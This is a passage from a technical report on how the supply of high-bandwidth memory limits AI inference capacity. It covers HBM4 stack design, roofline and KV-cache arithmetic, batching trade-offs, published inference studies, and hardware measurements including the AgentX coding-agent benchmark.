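# High-bandwidth memory supply as a constraint on AI inference capacity

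## High-bandwidth memory and its role in running a language model

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several DRAM chips stacked vertically right beside a processor, which lets the processor read from them very quickly. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, including laptops and ordinary servers. Most chips used to train or run large AI models have HBM, and three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it.

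The capacity of a chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured in gigabytes (GB), limits the size of the model and the number of conversations the chip can hold. Its bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s), limits how fast the chip can read that data. When a model is writing text, reading from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A shortage of HBM could therefore limit how many AI systems run at once, even where processors and electricity are plentiful.

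### Inside a stack

Chipmakers process silicon in discs called wafers, then cut each wafer into small rectangles called dies. The base die, at the bottom of an HBM stack, consists of logic circuits that pass signals between the memory above it and the processor beside it. For HBM4, the newest generation on the market, Samsung makes the base die on a 4-nanometre logic process (Samsung, 2026). SK Hynix turned to the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC for help with its base die, according to a company release reposted by TechPowerUp.

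An HBM4 stack has between four and sixteen DRAM dies on top of its base. Thin vertical conductors called through-silicon vias run through the dies and connect every layer to the base. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix completes development of HBM4* reports that SK Hynix sets the memory dies in place, bonds them all in a single heating step and then fills the gaps between the layers. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* puts the current limit on stack height at 775 microns. Fitting more layers under that limit is one of several reasons why stacks are hard to make.

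An HBM stack and its processor sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose fine wiring connects them. The industry calls this kind of assembly advanced packaging, and the best-known process for it is TSMC's CoWoS. AMD's MI455X, an AI chip launched in July 2026, has two large dies for cache and internal wiring, with the computing dies stacked on top. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* reports that a version of CoWoS connects each of these large dies to six HBM4 stacks. Memory can't be added to such a package after assembly, so a chipmaker that is short of stacks has to ship fewer chips or design chips with less memory.

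### Where the bandwidth comes from

The bandwidth of a stack is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each pin. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. It specifies 2,048 data pins per stack, each running at up to 8 gigabits per second. At eight bits to the byte, that gives one stack a maximum bandwidth of 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 TB/s.

An ordinary memory module has pins as fast as an HBM stack's, but far fewer of them. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares an HBM4 stack with a module of DDR5, the current standard for servers, both running at 6.4 Gb/s per pin. The stack delivers 1,638 GB/s and the module 51 GB/s, entirely because the stack has 32 times as many data lines as the module's 64. A circuit board has no room for thousands of wires running several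 centimetres from a socket to a processor, but an interposer can fit that many because its wires are much finer and cross only a few millimetres.

Short wires also save energy. In the same comparison, HBM4 moves 41 GB/s per watt and DDR5 moves 4. However, the DDR5 module uses less power per gigabyte stored, holding 64 GB at 12 watts, while the HBM4 stack holds 48 GB at 40 watts. Ordinary DRAM is therefore a reasonable place for data that the processor seldom needs.

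JEDEC has also prepared a variant called SPHBM4, which puts the same DRAM dies on a different base die with fewer pins, so that the stack can be mounted on a cheaper organic substrate. SPHBM4 would relieve a shortage of interposers but not a shortage of DRAM dies.

The table gives the maximum figures for the last four generations, as Ma and Patterson list them.

| Generation | Year | Data pins | Speed per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | DRAM dies | Capacity per stack (GB) |
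|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

Up to HBM3E, each gain in bandwidth came from faster pins. HBM4 doubled the number of pins instead, and its standard specifies a lower data rate per pin than HBM3E reached.

The manufacturers have already exceeded that standard on speed. Samsung began mass production in February 2026 at 11.7 Gb/s per pin. Its headline figure of 3.3 TB/s per stack corresponds to 13 Gb/s, which it gives as the upper limit; 11.7 Gb/s works out to 3.0 TB/s. Micron (2026) advertises over 11 Gb/s and 2.8 TB/s, which are consistent with each other. SK Hynix promised 10 Gb/s, or about 2.6 TB/s, and reportedly began mass-production shipments to NVIDIA at the end of June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly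 starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*). On capacity, the products are behind the standard. The stacks that all three sell in volume have twelve dies and hold up to 36 GB, and in March Micron was only sending out samples of a 48 GB, sixteen-die version. The next generation, HBM4E, should reach 48 GB with twelve dies and up to 4 TB/s, according to an SK Hynix preview (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*).

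### How much HBM an AI chip carries

Most of the main AI chips carry between four and twelve stacks. In the table below, the Rubin figures come from NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, and the MI series figures come from AMD. The memory figures for Trainium3 come from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the number of stacks comes from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. The figures for Google's TPUs come from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, and the TPU stack counts assume 36 GB per stack. The capacities of NVIDIA's older Blackwell chips, GB200 and GB300, come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* and SemiAnalysis, and their bandwidth follows from SemiAnalysis's comparison with Rubin.

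| Chip | Memory | Stacks | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200, per processor | HBM3E | 8 | 192 | 8 |
| NVIDIA GB300, per processor | HBM3E | 8 | 288 | 8 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 288 | 19.2 |
| AMD MI355X | HBM3E | 8 | 288 | 8 |
| AMD MI455X | HBM4 | 12 | 432 | 23.3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | HBM3E | 4 | 144 | 4.9 |
| Google TPU 8t (training) | HBM3E | 6 (implied) | 216 | 6.5 |
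| Google TPU 8i (inference) | HBM3E | 8 (implied) | 288 | 8.6 |

NVIDIA's Rubin gets 19.2 TB/s from eight stacks, or about 9.4 Gb/s per pin, which is above the HBM4 standard's maximum but below the speeds that all three suppliers advertise. AMD's MI455X gets 23.3 TB/s from twelve stacks, or about 7.6 Gb/s per pin, which is within the standard. AMD's total is higher because it uses more stacks, although each one is slower than NVIDIA's.

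NVIDIA's memory bandwidth figure for Rubin has changed considerably. NVIDIA advertised 13 TB/s in March 2025 and then, according to SemiAnalysis, asked memory makers for much faster pins to catch up with AMD, which raised the target to 22 TB/s. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*, relaying another outlet, put early shipments nearer 20 TB/s because suppliers had trouble reaching the required speed. The report is second-hand, but NVIDIA's current listing of 19.2 TB/s is consistent with it. If it is right, limits on HBM production can slow the memory on each chip as well as reduce the number of chips, so a chip count alone would not capture their full effect.

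### One request, followed through a model

Suppose a programmer gives a language model several files of code, describes a bug, and asks the model to fix it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, the input is 30,000 tokens and the answer will add 1,000 more.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed in training and do not change while it answers. The weights must be in memory before the model can run. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 GB, so it needs at least four Rubin chips to hold it. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the model, the experts, are used for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 experts. This design reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory for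 each token, but all the experts must still be kept in memory because the next token may need any of them.

Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once. It can apply each weight it fetches from memory to thousands of tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, and Ma and Patterson describe this phase as often limited by computing power. For every token, prefill also produces intermediate results that the model will need later. These results make up the key-value cache, or KV cache, which grows in proportion to the combined length of the input and output.

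Decode, the second phase, produces the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the weights it needs and the KV cache, does comparatively little arithmetic, and adds the new token's results to the cache. The 1,000-token repair takes about 1,000 such rounds, each of which has to wait for the one before. Decode is therefore usually memory-bound, meaning that the speed of reading memory limits it rather than the speed of arithmetic.

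The chip rereads a large model's weights from HBM because its on-chip memory is too small to hold them. This memory, called SRAM, is faster than HBM, but the TPU 8i has only 384 MB of it, compared with 288 GB of HBM. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says the company sized this SRAM for the KV cache of reasoning models, which may reduce HBM traffic. Ma and Patterson recount that the chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM by filling whole chips with SRAM, but both later had to add external DRAM as models grew.

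The ordinary DRAM attached to a server's main processor has more capacity than HBM but is much slower for the AI chips to read. NVIDIA pairs two Rubin chips with one main processor. The two chips read their combined 576 GB of HBM at 38.5 TB/s, while the link to the main processor and its memory, up to 1.5 TB, carries 1.8 TB/s. An operator can store the cache of an idle conversation in that DRAM, but decoding from it would be many times slower than decoding from HBM.

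Operators avoid much of the waste in decode by batching, which means serving many requests in the same step. If a hundred programmers are waiting for answers from the same model, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all hundred requests. Increasing the number of requests in a step, called the batch size, raises total output with little extra reading of weights. But each request needs its own KV cache, and all the caches have to fit in the memory that the weights leave free. Each request in the batch can be a separate instance of the model, a running copy working on its own task, and the instances share one set of weights. Memory capacity therefore limits how many instances a group of chips can hold, and bandwidth limits how fast they work.

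Ma and Patterson note that many operators run prefill and decode on different servers, which lets them reserve the chips with the best memory for decode.

### Bits shipped, capacity installed and bandwidth installed

HBM supply is measured in three ways that are easy to confuse. Memory makers and market analysts mostly count bits shipped per year. Installed capacity, the total gigabytes of HBM on all the chips now running, limits how many instances of a model can run. The combined speed of those instances depends on a third measure, the total memory bandwidth of those chips, which sets its upper limit.

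Shipments are measured per year, while installed capacity is the total accumulated from past shipments, minus memory that has failed or been retired. If data centres hold 100 units of HBM and factories ship 50 a year, installed capacity grows by half in the first year, even with no growth in shipments. If shipments double to 100, installed capacity doubles. The growth rate of one therefore cannot be used as the growth rate of the other. Installed capacity also lags shipments, because a stack that leaves the factory still has to go into a chip, a server and a building with power.

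Bandwidth can change while the number of bits stays the same. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, about 12 million GB of HBM and 800,000 TB/s of bandwidth. The same number of GB300 processors would hold just as much data but read it at 320,000 TB/s. The two sites would look the same in a forecast measured in bits. Capacity and bandwidth can even move in opposite directions. Google's TPU 8t has 12.5% more capacity than its predecessor, Ironwood, but 11.5% less bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, citing an outside analysis, attributes the lower bandwidth to Google choosing slower memory to improve yield (the share of units that work) and reduce the cost per chip.

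### What it would mean for HBM to be the limit

An input is the binding constraint on output if more of it would raise output while more of the other inputs would not. For example, a chip designer might have enough processor dies and packaging slots for 1.2 million chips, but enough HBM stacks for only one million. Eight more stacks would allow it to make one more chip, while another processor die would not increase output. Once it has stacks for 1.2 million chips, HBM is no longer the only binding input, and further stacks go unused unless the supply of dies and packaging also grows. Later in the supply chain, electricity or finished data centers can become the binding constraint.

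Whether decode is memory-bound is a separate question from whether HBM supply limits the number of chips. "Memory-bound" describes what happens inside an existing chip, so decode can be memory-bound in a year when packaging or power limits how many chips go into service. Extra HBM might still help in such a year if designers can fit more or faster stacks on each chip, but it would not increase the number of chips. HBM supply can also limit the number of chips even when many of them spend their time on prefill, which is limited by arithmetic.

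Is HBM currently the binding constraint on how much AI inference the world can run? How fast can HBM output grow, in both capacity and bandwidth?

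## Theory of how memory limits token generation

At each step of generating text, a chip fetches numbers from memory and does arithmetic on them. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the step takes. Simple formulas show which is slower and how many requests a given amount of HBM can serve.

### The roofline rule

Engineers compare the two using arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. An operation is one addition or multiplication. If memory delivers B bytes per second and the program does I operations per byte, the data arrives fast enough for B × I operations per second. The chip also has a peak arithmetic speed, P, which it can't exceed however quickly data arrives. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the resulting rule, which engineers call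 the roofline model:

operations per second ≤ the smaller of P and B × I

The two limits are equal when I = P/B. Memory bandwidth limits speed below that intensity, and arithmetic limits it above. NVIDIA's H100, an older AI chip that many studies use as an example, performs up to 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads memory at 3.35 TB/s. Its crossover is therefore about 295 operations per byte, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026).

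Decoding a single request falls far below the crossover intensity. To produce a token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte it reads. At that intensity, an H100 can use only about 0.3% of its arithmetic speed. In prefill, the chip uses each weight for every input token, so a 1,000-token input raises the intensity to about 1,000 operations per byte, well above the crossover.

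### The shortest possible decode step

In each decode step, the chip has to read the weights once, plus the KV cache of every request in the batch. The step can't be shorter than the time this reading takes at full bandwidth:

shortest step time = (weights + batch size × KV cache per request) ÷ bandwidth

In the formula, weights and cache are in bytes. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) uses this count of bytes per step, and *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses the formula for a single request. The formula gives the minimum time per step. Real steps take longer because chips don't sustain their peak bandwidth and software adds delays.

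The size of the cache depends on the model's design. In each of its layers, a language model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far. Most models store several such pairs per layer, one for each "KV head". Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key or value. At two bytes per number, its cache takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A single request with 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB.

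Among the six models that Singh lists, the key-value cache ranges from 0.07 MB per token for DeepSeek-V2 to 0.82 MB for Llama-2-13B. Llama-2-13B is a small model with an older design, so a model with few weights can still need a lot of memory per request.

### What batching can and cannot spread

The formula counts the weights only once but multiplies the cache by the batch size, because requests share the weights and each has its own cache. Each step produces one token per request, so the most a chip can produce is:

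tokens per second = batch size × bandwidth ÷ (weights + batch size × KV cache per request)

With a small batch, the chip mostly reads weights, and doubling the batch nearly doubles output. As the batch grows very large, caches make up most of the data read, and output approaches a ceiling equal to the bandwidth divided by the size of one request's cache. If caches make up 20% of the data read in each step, output is 20% of this ceiling.

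The cache's share of memory reads can rise quickly as the number of requests grows. For Llama-3-8B with long texts, *HiKV* (2026) puts that share at around 20% with one request and over 90% with 64.

Singh concludes that decode is memory-bound in every practical case, even with large batches. On an H100, a batch needs about 295 requests before the arithmetic on the weights takes as long as reading them. Singh calculates that at that batch size, Llama-3-70B reads more cache than weights once each request passes 1,400 tokens. With 128,000 tokens per request, no batch size allows more than 11.3 operations per byte, compared with the 295 required for arithmetic to become the limit on that chip. The conclusion holds for models with a conventional cache layout like Llama-3-70B's, but some newer designs do far more arithmetic on each byte of cache.

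*TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) notes that memory capacity also limits the gains from batching, because each added user needs room for another cache.

### A worked example

*FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with round numbers. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 GB at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, which leaves 16 GB for caches. A request with 8,000 tokens needs about 2 GB of cache, so at most eight such requests fit at once.

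With eight requests, the chip reads all 80 GB in each step. At 3.35 TB/s this takes about 24 milliseconds (ms). The arithmetic on the weights requires 2 × 32 billion × 8, or 512 billion, operations, which take about 0.5 ms at peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for about 98% of the step. Eight tokens every 24 ms is about 335 tokens per second, or 42 for each request.

If the same chip had twice the memory capacity but the same bandwidth, the weights would still take up 64 GB, leaving 96 GB for caches, enough for 48 requests. Each step would produce six times as many tokens but take twice as long, because the chip would have twice as much to read. The table compares this with other changes to the chip.

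| Chip | Requests that fit | Step time (ms) | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB, 3.35 TB/s) | 8 | 24 | 335 | 42 |
| Double the capacity | 48 | 48 | 1,005 | 21 |
| Double the bandwidth | 8 | 12 | 670 | 84 |
| Double both | 48 | 24 | 2,010 | 42 |

Doubling the capacity triples total output but halves the speed of each request. The gain is large because the weights filled most of the original memory, while all of the added memory can hold caches. Further increases in capacity add less output. Another doubling, to 320 GB, would fit 128 requests but raise output only to 1,340 tokens per second, or about 10 per request. At the H100's bandwidth, the maximum for this model and text length is 1,675 tokens per second.

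### Sharing one model among several chips

The last row of the table also describes two ordinary H100s that share one copy of the model, with a combined 160 GB of memory and 6.7 TB/s of bandwidth. Because they store the weights once instead of twice, the pair can serve 48 requests, while two separate chips could serve only 16. Ignoring communication time, each chip in the pair produces about 1,005 tokens per second. A group of eight can serve 288 requests, and each chip produces about 1,500 tokens per second.

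As the group of chips grows, the weights take up a smaller share of its memory and caches take up nearly all the rest. The number of requests the group can hold approaches its total HBM capacity divided by the cache size of one request, and its output in tokens per second approaches its total bandwidth divided by that same cache size. The limit of eight requests comes from using one small chip on its own, so large operators can mostly avoid it, but they are still limited by the group's total HBM.

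### Long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

If the requests in the example grow from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, each needs about 8 GB of cache and only two fit on the H100. The memory is still full, so each step still takes 24 ms, and total output falls to a quarter. A large group of chips loses output in about the same proportion. This matters for AI agents that work on a task for hours, because their text keeps getting longer.

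The effect is weaker when a chip serves only one request. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family, needs so little cache for one short text that nearly all the data read is weights. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) finds that the cache's share of all reads for this model grows from 0.5% at 512 tokens to 24.2% at 32,000.

In mixture-of-experts models, the weights side of the formula depends on batch size. A chip that serves one request can skip most of the experts, but different requests use different experts, so a larger batch soon uses almost all of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch uses, assuming that tokens choose experts at random. For DeepSeek-V3, that share is about 64% with a batch of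 32 and about 96% with a batch of 100.

In the batch of 100, each expert still handles only about three tokens on average, so the chip reads nearly all the weights but does little computation with each one. These models therefore need much larger batches than ordinary models, and the caches for those batches take up more memory. The design reduces arithmetic but makes decode depend even more on HBM.

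### The LIMINAL limit study

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, extends these formulas to groups of up to 128 chips. Its model, LIMINAL, takes the longer of the time for arithmetic and the time for reading memory, then adds the time that chips spend waiting for one another. The study applies LIMINAL to Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3, with texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens.

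LIMINAL's assumptions are optimistic about the hardware, so its results are upper limits. It assumes that data always arrives in time for the arithmetic, software adds no delay, and every weight takes up one byte. Chips have to synchronise three times per layer, but each synchronisation takes only 0.2 microseconds in a small group and 1.5 microseconds in a large one. When Davies and colleagues compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulator of a commercial chip, LIMINAL's speeds were 1.6 to 2.3 times higher than the simulator's.

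The baseline chip has 96 GB of HBM and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, about as much as one of the two dies in NVIDIA's Blackwell. A system needs 1,385 GB of memory to serve Llama-3-405B to 32 users with 128,000 tokens of context each. DeepSeek-V3 has more weights but needs only 762 GB, because its key-value caches are much smaller.

For a single user at that length, a group of 8 chips runs Llama-3-405B at up to 80 tokens per second, and a group of 128 chips at up to 743. Sixteen times the hardware gives only about nine times the speed, because synchronising the chips takes up a larger share of each step as the time spent reading memory shrinks. Doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of each chip also makes each user's output much faster, but further increases help less and less. In these small-batch cases, the chips use at most 1% of their arithmetic speed.

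The study also shows that, for Llama-3-70B with 4,000-token texts, lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second allows a batch large enough to raise output per watt nearly thirtyfold.

When the researchers fill the memory with 128,000-token requests, each user gets about 42 tokens per second, regardless of the model or the number of chips. This matches the simple formula, in which a full chip reads 96 GB at 4 TB/s in each step, taking 24 ms. With 4,000-token requests, some of the larger groups of chips give each user only 17 to 31 tokens per second. Memory can hold thousands of these shorter requests at once, and the arithmetic for such large batches takes longer than reading the memory.

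### Speed, cost and the network

Erdil, at the research organisation Epoch, models how fast an operator can serve an AI model at a given cost. Erdil uses the same basic form as LIMINAL and searches for the best batch size and number of chips, assuming H100s that rent for $2 an hour and reach 75% of peak bandwidth. Communication takes much longer than in LIMINAL because Erdil uses delays from NVIDIA's networking software, which start at 6.8 microseconds per exchange.

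With these delays, Erdil finds that communication between chips limits the speed of short-text answers more than memory bandwidth does. Adding chips reduces the time spent reading weights but increases the time spent on communication, so past a certain point it makes each answer slower. Llama-3-70B, for example, has 80 layers, and Erdil assumes four exchanges between chips in each, or 320 per token. On eight H100s in one server, Erdil's formula gives about 2.9 ms for the exchanges, while reading the 140 GB of weights takes 5.2 ms at full bandwidth. On 64 chips in eight servers, reading takes 0.7 ms and the exchanges take 7.7 ms.

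At the best group size, doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%. Erdil points to Groq's chips, whose on-chip memory provides up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100 has. In data from 2024, they were generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest NVIDIA service.

That finding concerns the speed of one answer. An operator that wants the most total output can use fewer chips per copy of the model and larger batches, which reduces the share of each step spent on communication. For AI agents working in parallel, total output may matter more than the speed of each one.

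In Erdil's model, memory bandwidth is also the main limit when texts are long. Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, stores about 360 KB of cache per token. At 100,000 tokens of text, the chip has to read 36 GB of cache for every token it generates. With an H100 at $2 an hour, this reading alone costs about $6 per million generated tokens, and a larger batch doesn't reduce that cost. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 KB per token, so the same reading costs about a sixth as much.

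Erdil also argues that memory capacity rarely limits efficient use of NVIDIA's chips. An H100 takes about 24 ms to read its 80 GB of memory. If a user wants more than 41 tokens per second, each step has to be shorter than that, so the chip can't read its whole memory in one step and adding capacity wouldn't help.

The argument is sound for data that the chip reads in every step, but it leaves out two cases that matter for AI agents. First, many agents can work at lower speeds. In the Qwen example, serving 48 requests at 21 tokens per second each produced three times as many tokens per second in total as serving 8 requests at 42. Second, some data has to stay in memory even though the chip doesn't read it in every step, such as the cache of an agent that is waiting for a program to finish.

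The same division of bandwidth by capacity gives different results for newer chips. NVIDIA's GB300, with 288 GB at 8 TB/s, can read its full memory 28 times per second. Rubin has the same capacity but reads it at 19.2 TB/s, or 67 times per second. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, the number of agents would therefore be limited by bandwidth on a GB300 and by capacity on a Rubin chip. A forecast of how many agents the world's HBM can support needs both its capacity and its bandwidth, along with an assumption about how fast each agent writes.

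### When arithmetic is the limit

Prefill, the stage when the model processes the input, is the main case where arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits speed. On an H100, this happens once the input is longer than about 300 tokens, and most coding requests are far longer.

Suppose Qwen3-32B serves a request with 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In prefill, the arithmetic on the weights alone would take an H100 about 1.9 seconds at peak speed. In decode, the chip would have to read a cache of about 7.5 GB once for each output token, which would take about 2.2 seconds in total. Reading the weights adds little to this in a large group of chips with big batches, so the request needs nearly as much time for arithmetic as for memory reads, even though its decode phase is heavily memory-bound.

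Operators can avoid some prefill by keeping caches from earlier turns of a conversation. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek figures showing that stored caches covered 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens it processed in a day. DeepSeek still used about 764 chips for prefill, compared with about 1,051 for decode. Davies and colleagues study only decode, partly because, they note, DeepSeek-V3's deployment has ten times as many nodes for decode as for prefill. The figures Wang and colleagues cite suggest a much more even split, so a study of decode alone may overstate how much memory limits the whole service.

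Arithmetic can also limit decode in models with compressed caches. DeepSeek-V3 stores its keys and values in compact form and does more arithmetic on each byte. Erdil estimates that arithmetic often becomes the limit for such models at texts as short as 10,000 tokens. LIMINAL puts the intensity of DeepSeek-V3's attention, the part of the model that uses the cache, at about 512 operations per byte. This is slightly below the baseline chip's crossover of about 562, so memory and arithmetic would be almost in balance during attention. LIMINAL's HBM4 chip has the same arithmetic speed but 18 TB/s of bandwidth, which puts its crossover at 125, so arithmetic would limit attention there. The whole model has a lower intensity because the chip also has to read the weights. With 128,000-token texts, it is about 4 operations per byte for one user and 90 for 32 users, so memory is still the limit on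 both chips. Arithmetic would become the limit on the HBM4 chip only with larger batches.

### Are AI chips badly designed for decode?

Ma and Patterson argue that current AI chips are a poor match for decode. Designers make the processor die as large as possible, fill it with arithmetic units, surround it with HBM stacks and connect the chips with a high-bandwidth network. This design suits training and prefill, but decode needs more memory capacity and bandwidth. Decode also sends small, frequent messages between chips, so low network latency matters more than high network bandwidth. Erdil's results support the point about networks.

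The arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold, which has been cited as evidence of a widening gap. The arithmetic figure is for 64-bit operations, which scientific simulations use and language models generally don't. For 16-bit arithmetic, Singh puts the crossover from memory-limited to compute-limited work at 295 operations per byte for the H100 and 281 for the newer B200. Both chips can still do far more arithmetic per byte than decode can use, but on this measure the gap did not grow between the two generations.

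Ma and Patterson recommend four changes: stacks of flash memory with about ten times the capacity of HBM, processors close to the memory, memory stacked directly with logic, and networks with shorter delays. Frequent writes wear out flash, so Ma and Patterson would use it for weights and slow-changing text and keep the KV cache in DRAM.

If memory limits decode, a processor die without HBM adds very little to the number of tokens a data centre can generate, while extra HBM beside an existing processor could add a lot. Chipmakers can't leave out the arithmetic units, because prefill needs them. But prefill uses much less memory bandwidth, so operators that already separate the two phases could put slower, cheaper memory on their prefill chips and save HBM for decode.

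## Measurements of memory limits on real hardware

The decode-time formula assumes a chip reads its memory at full speed throughout each step. In practice, a chip serving a single request can fall well short of that speed, and a chip serving many long requests often runs out of memory first.

### One request at a time

In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Josef Chen timed three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA chips whose memory speeds differ by up to a factor of 11. The H100 and the older A100 use HBM, while the L40S and L4 use GDDR6, a kind of DRAM designed for graphics cards. Chen ran each model with 16-bit weights, a batch size of one and four text lengths between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and took the median time of 30 decode steps for each combination. Four of the 48 combinations of model, chip and text length failed because the L4 ran out of memory.

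Dividing the formula's minimum time by the measured time gives the share of peak bandwidth that each chip achieved.

| Chip | Peak bandwidth (GB/s) | Qwen-2.5-7B, 2,048 tokens | Mistral-7B, 2,048 tokens | Mistral-7B, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 81% | 74% | 35% |
| L40S | 864 | 72% | 52% | 34% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 31% | 26% | 19% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 27% | 24% | 19% |

The H100's memory is 11 times as fast as the L4's, but with short texts it generated Qwen's tokens only 3.7 times as fast.

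Chen attributes this to how the server launches work on the chip. Each decode step of the Qwen model runs about 280 small programs, called kernels, which the server's main processor launches one by one. On the L4, each kernel spends so long reading memory that the launches add little time, but the H100 finishes each kernel quickly and then waits for the next. To test this explanation, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole sequence of kernels and replays it with one command. Over ten fresh runs, this cut the H100's average step from 14.8 to 11.8 ms, a speedup of 1.26 times, compared with a gain of only 3% on the L4.

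The test supports Chen's explanation for only part of the gap. At full bandwidth the H100's step would take 4.6 ms, so even with CUDA Graphs it took about 2.6 times the minimum. Launch delays also can't explain why the L4 did so much worse with long texts. Chen suggests that the arithmetic of attention became significant at those lengths.

Inefficient software is another likely cause. When the H100 served four requests of 16,384 tokens each, the weights and caches should have used about 19 GB, but memory use reached 79 GB. The step took 55 ms, while reading 19 GB takes less than 6 ms. Chen ran the models in general-purpose PyTorch code, whereas operators use serving engines such as vLLM, which manage memory more efficiently and already use CUDA Graphs on these chips.

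The 27% figure may therefore not apply to large batches, because a bigger batch gives each kernel more work without adding launches. Increasing the batch from one request to four lengthened the H100's step only from 11.8 to 14.8 ms, so the chip produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second. The benefit of CUDA Graphs shrank from 26% to 11%. Chen did not test batches larger than four.

Large models on newer chips can also leave bandwidth unused when they serve a single request. LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) reports just over 500 tokens per second for one request on eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights and uses about 40 billion of them per token, according to Sebastian Raschka. At four bits each, those 40 billion weights take 20 GB, which the eight chips could read in about 0.3 ms. Bandwidth alone would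 allow roughly 3,200 steps per second, over six times the measured rate. Delays in communication between chips, which Erdil found to be the main limit on short answers, probably account for much of the difference.

### AgentX and its recorded coding sessions

AI agents that write software put a very different load on memory. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, as part of InferenceX, its wider set of tests of AI chips and serving software. The firm's staff sent their agent traffic through a server that recorded every request (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The firm collected more than 8,000 sessions and published 393 of them, all from Anthropic's Claude Code.

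The published data contains no original text. The team cut each request into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced each block with a code, which stays the same when a later request begins with the same text. During a replay, software fills the blocks with synthetic programming text, so the lengths, timing and repetition stay close to the original. Each test starts partway through the sessions, so that some caches already exist, and runs for an hour. The team repeats the test with different numbers of simultaneous sessions to measure how total output trades off against speed for each user.

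The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Nearly all the input repeats the previous turn, so a chip that still has the KV cache can skip most of the prefill. Between turns, the agent runs a tool, such as a test of its code. The median gap is 3.84 seconds, and about 10% last longer than a minute. About 44% of sessions also start subagents, which do part of the task with their own text and cache.

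During these gaps, a cache takes up memory without the chip reading it, which is one of the cases Erdil's argument about capacity left out. Zhao and Liu (2026) observe in *Heterogeneous Computing* that a chip serving agents can use little of its arithmetic speed and little of its bandwidth at the same time. Idle caches help explain this, because once memory is full, the operator can't add requests that would use the spare speed and bandwidth. Zhao and Liu note that a coding agent's text can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens, and sometimes past a million.

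Cost figures also suggest that input costs more than decode for such agents. llm-d, an open-source project for running models on clusters, estimates that GLM-5.2 costs $0.05 to $0.08 in chip rental per million input tokens and $1.92 to $3.55 per million output tokens. The input rate is low because most input comes from the cache. But the median AgentX request has 320 times as many input tokens as output tokens, so at these rates its input would cost several times as much as its output. This result depends on how llm-d divides the rental between input and output, but it is consistent with the importance of keeping caches available.

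### What extra HBM capacity bought

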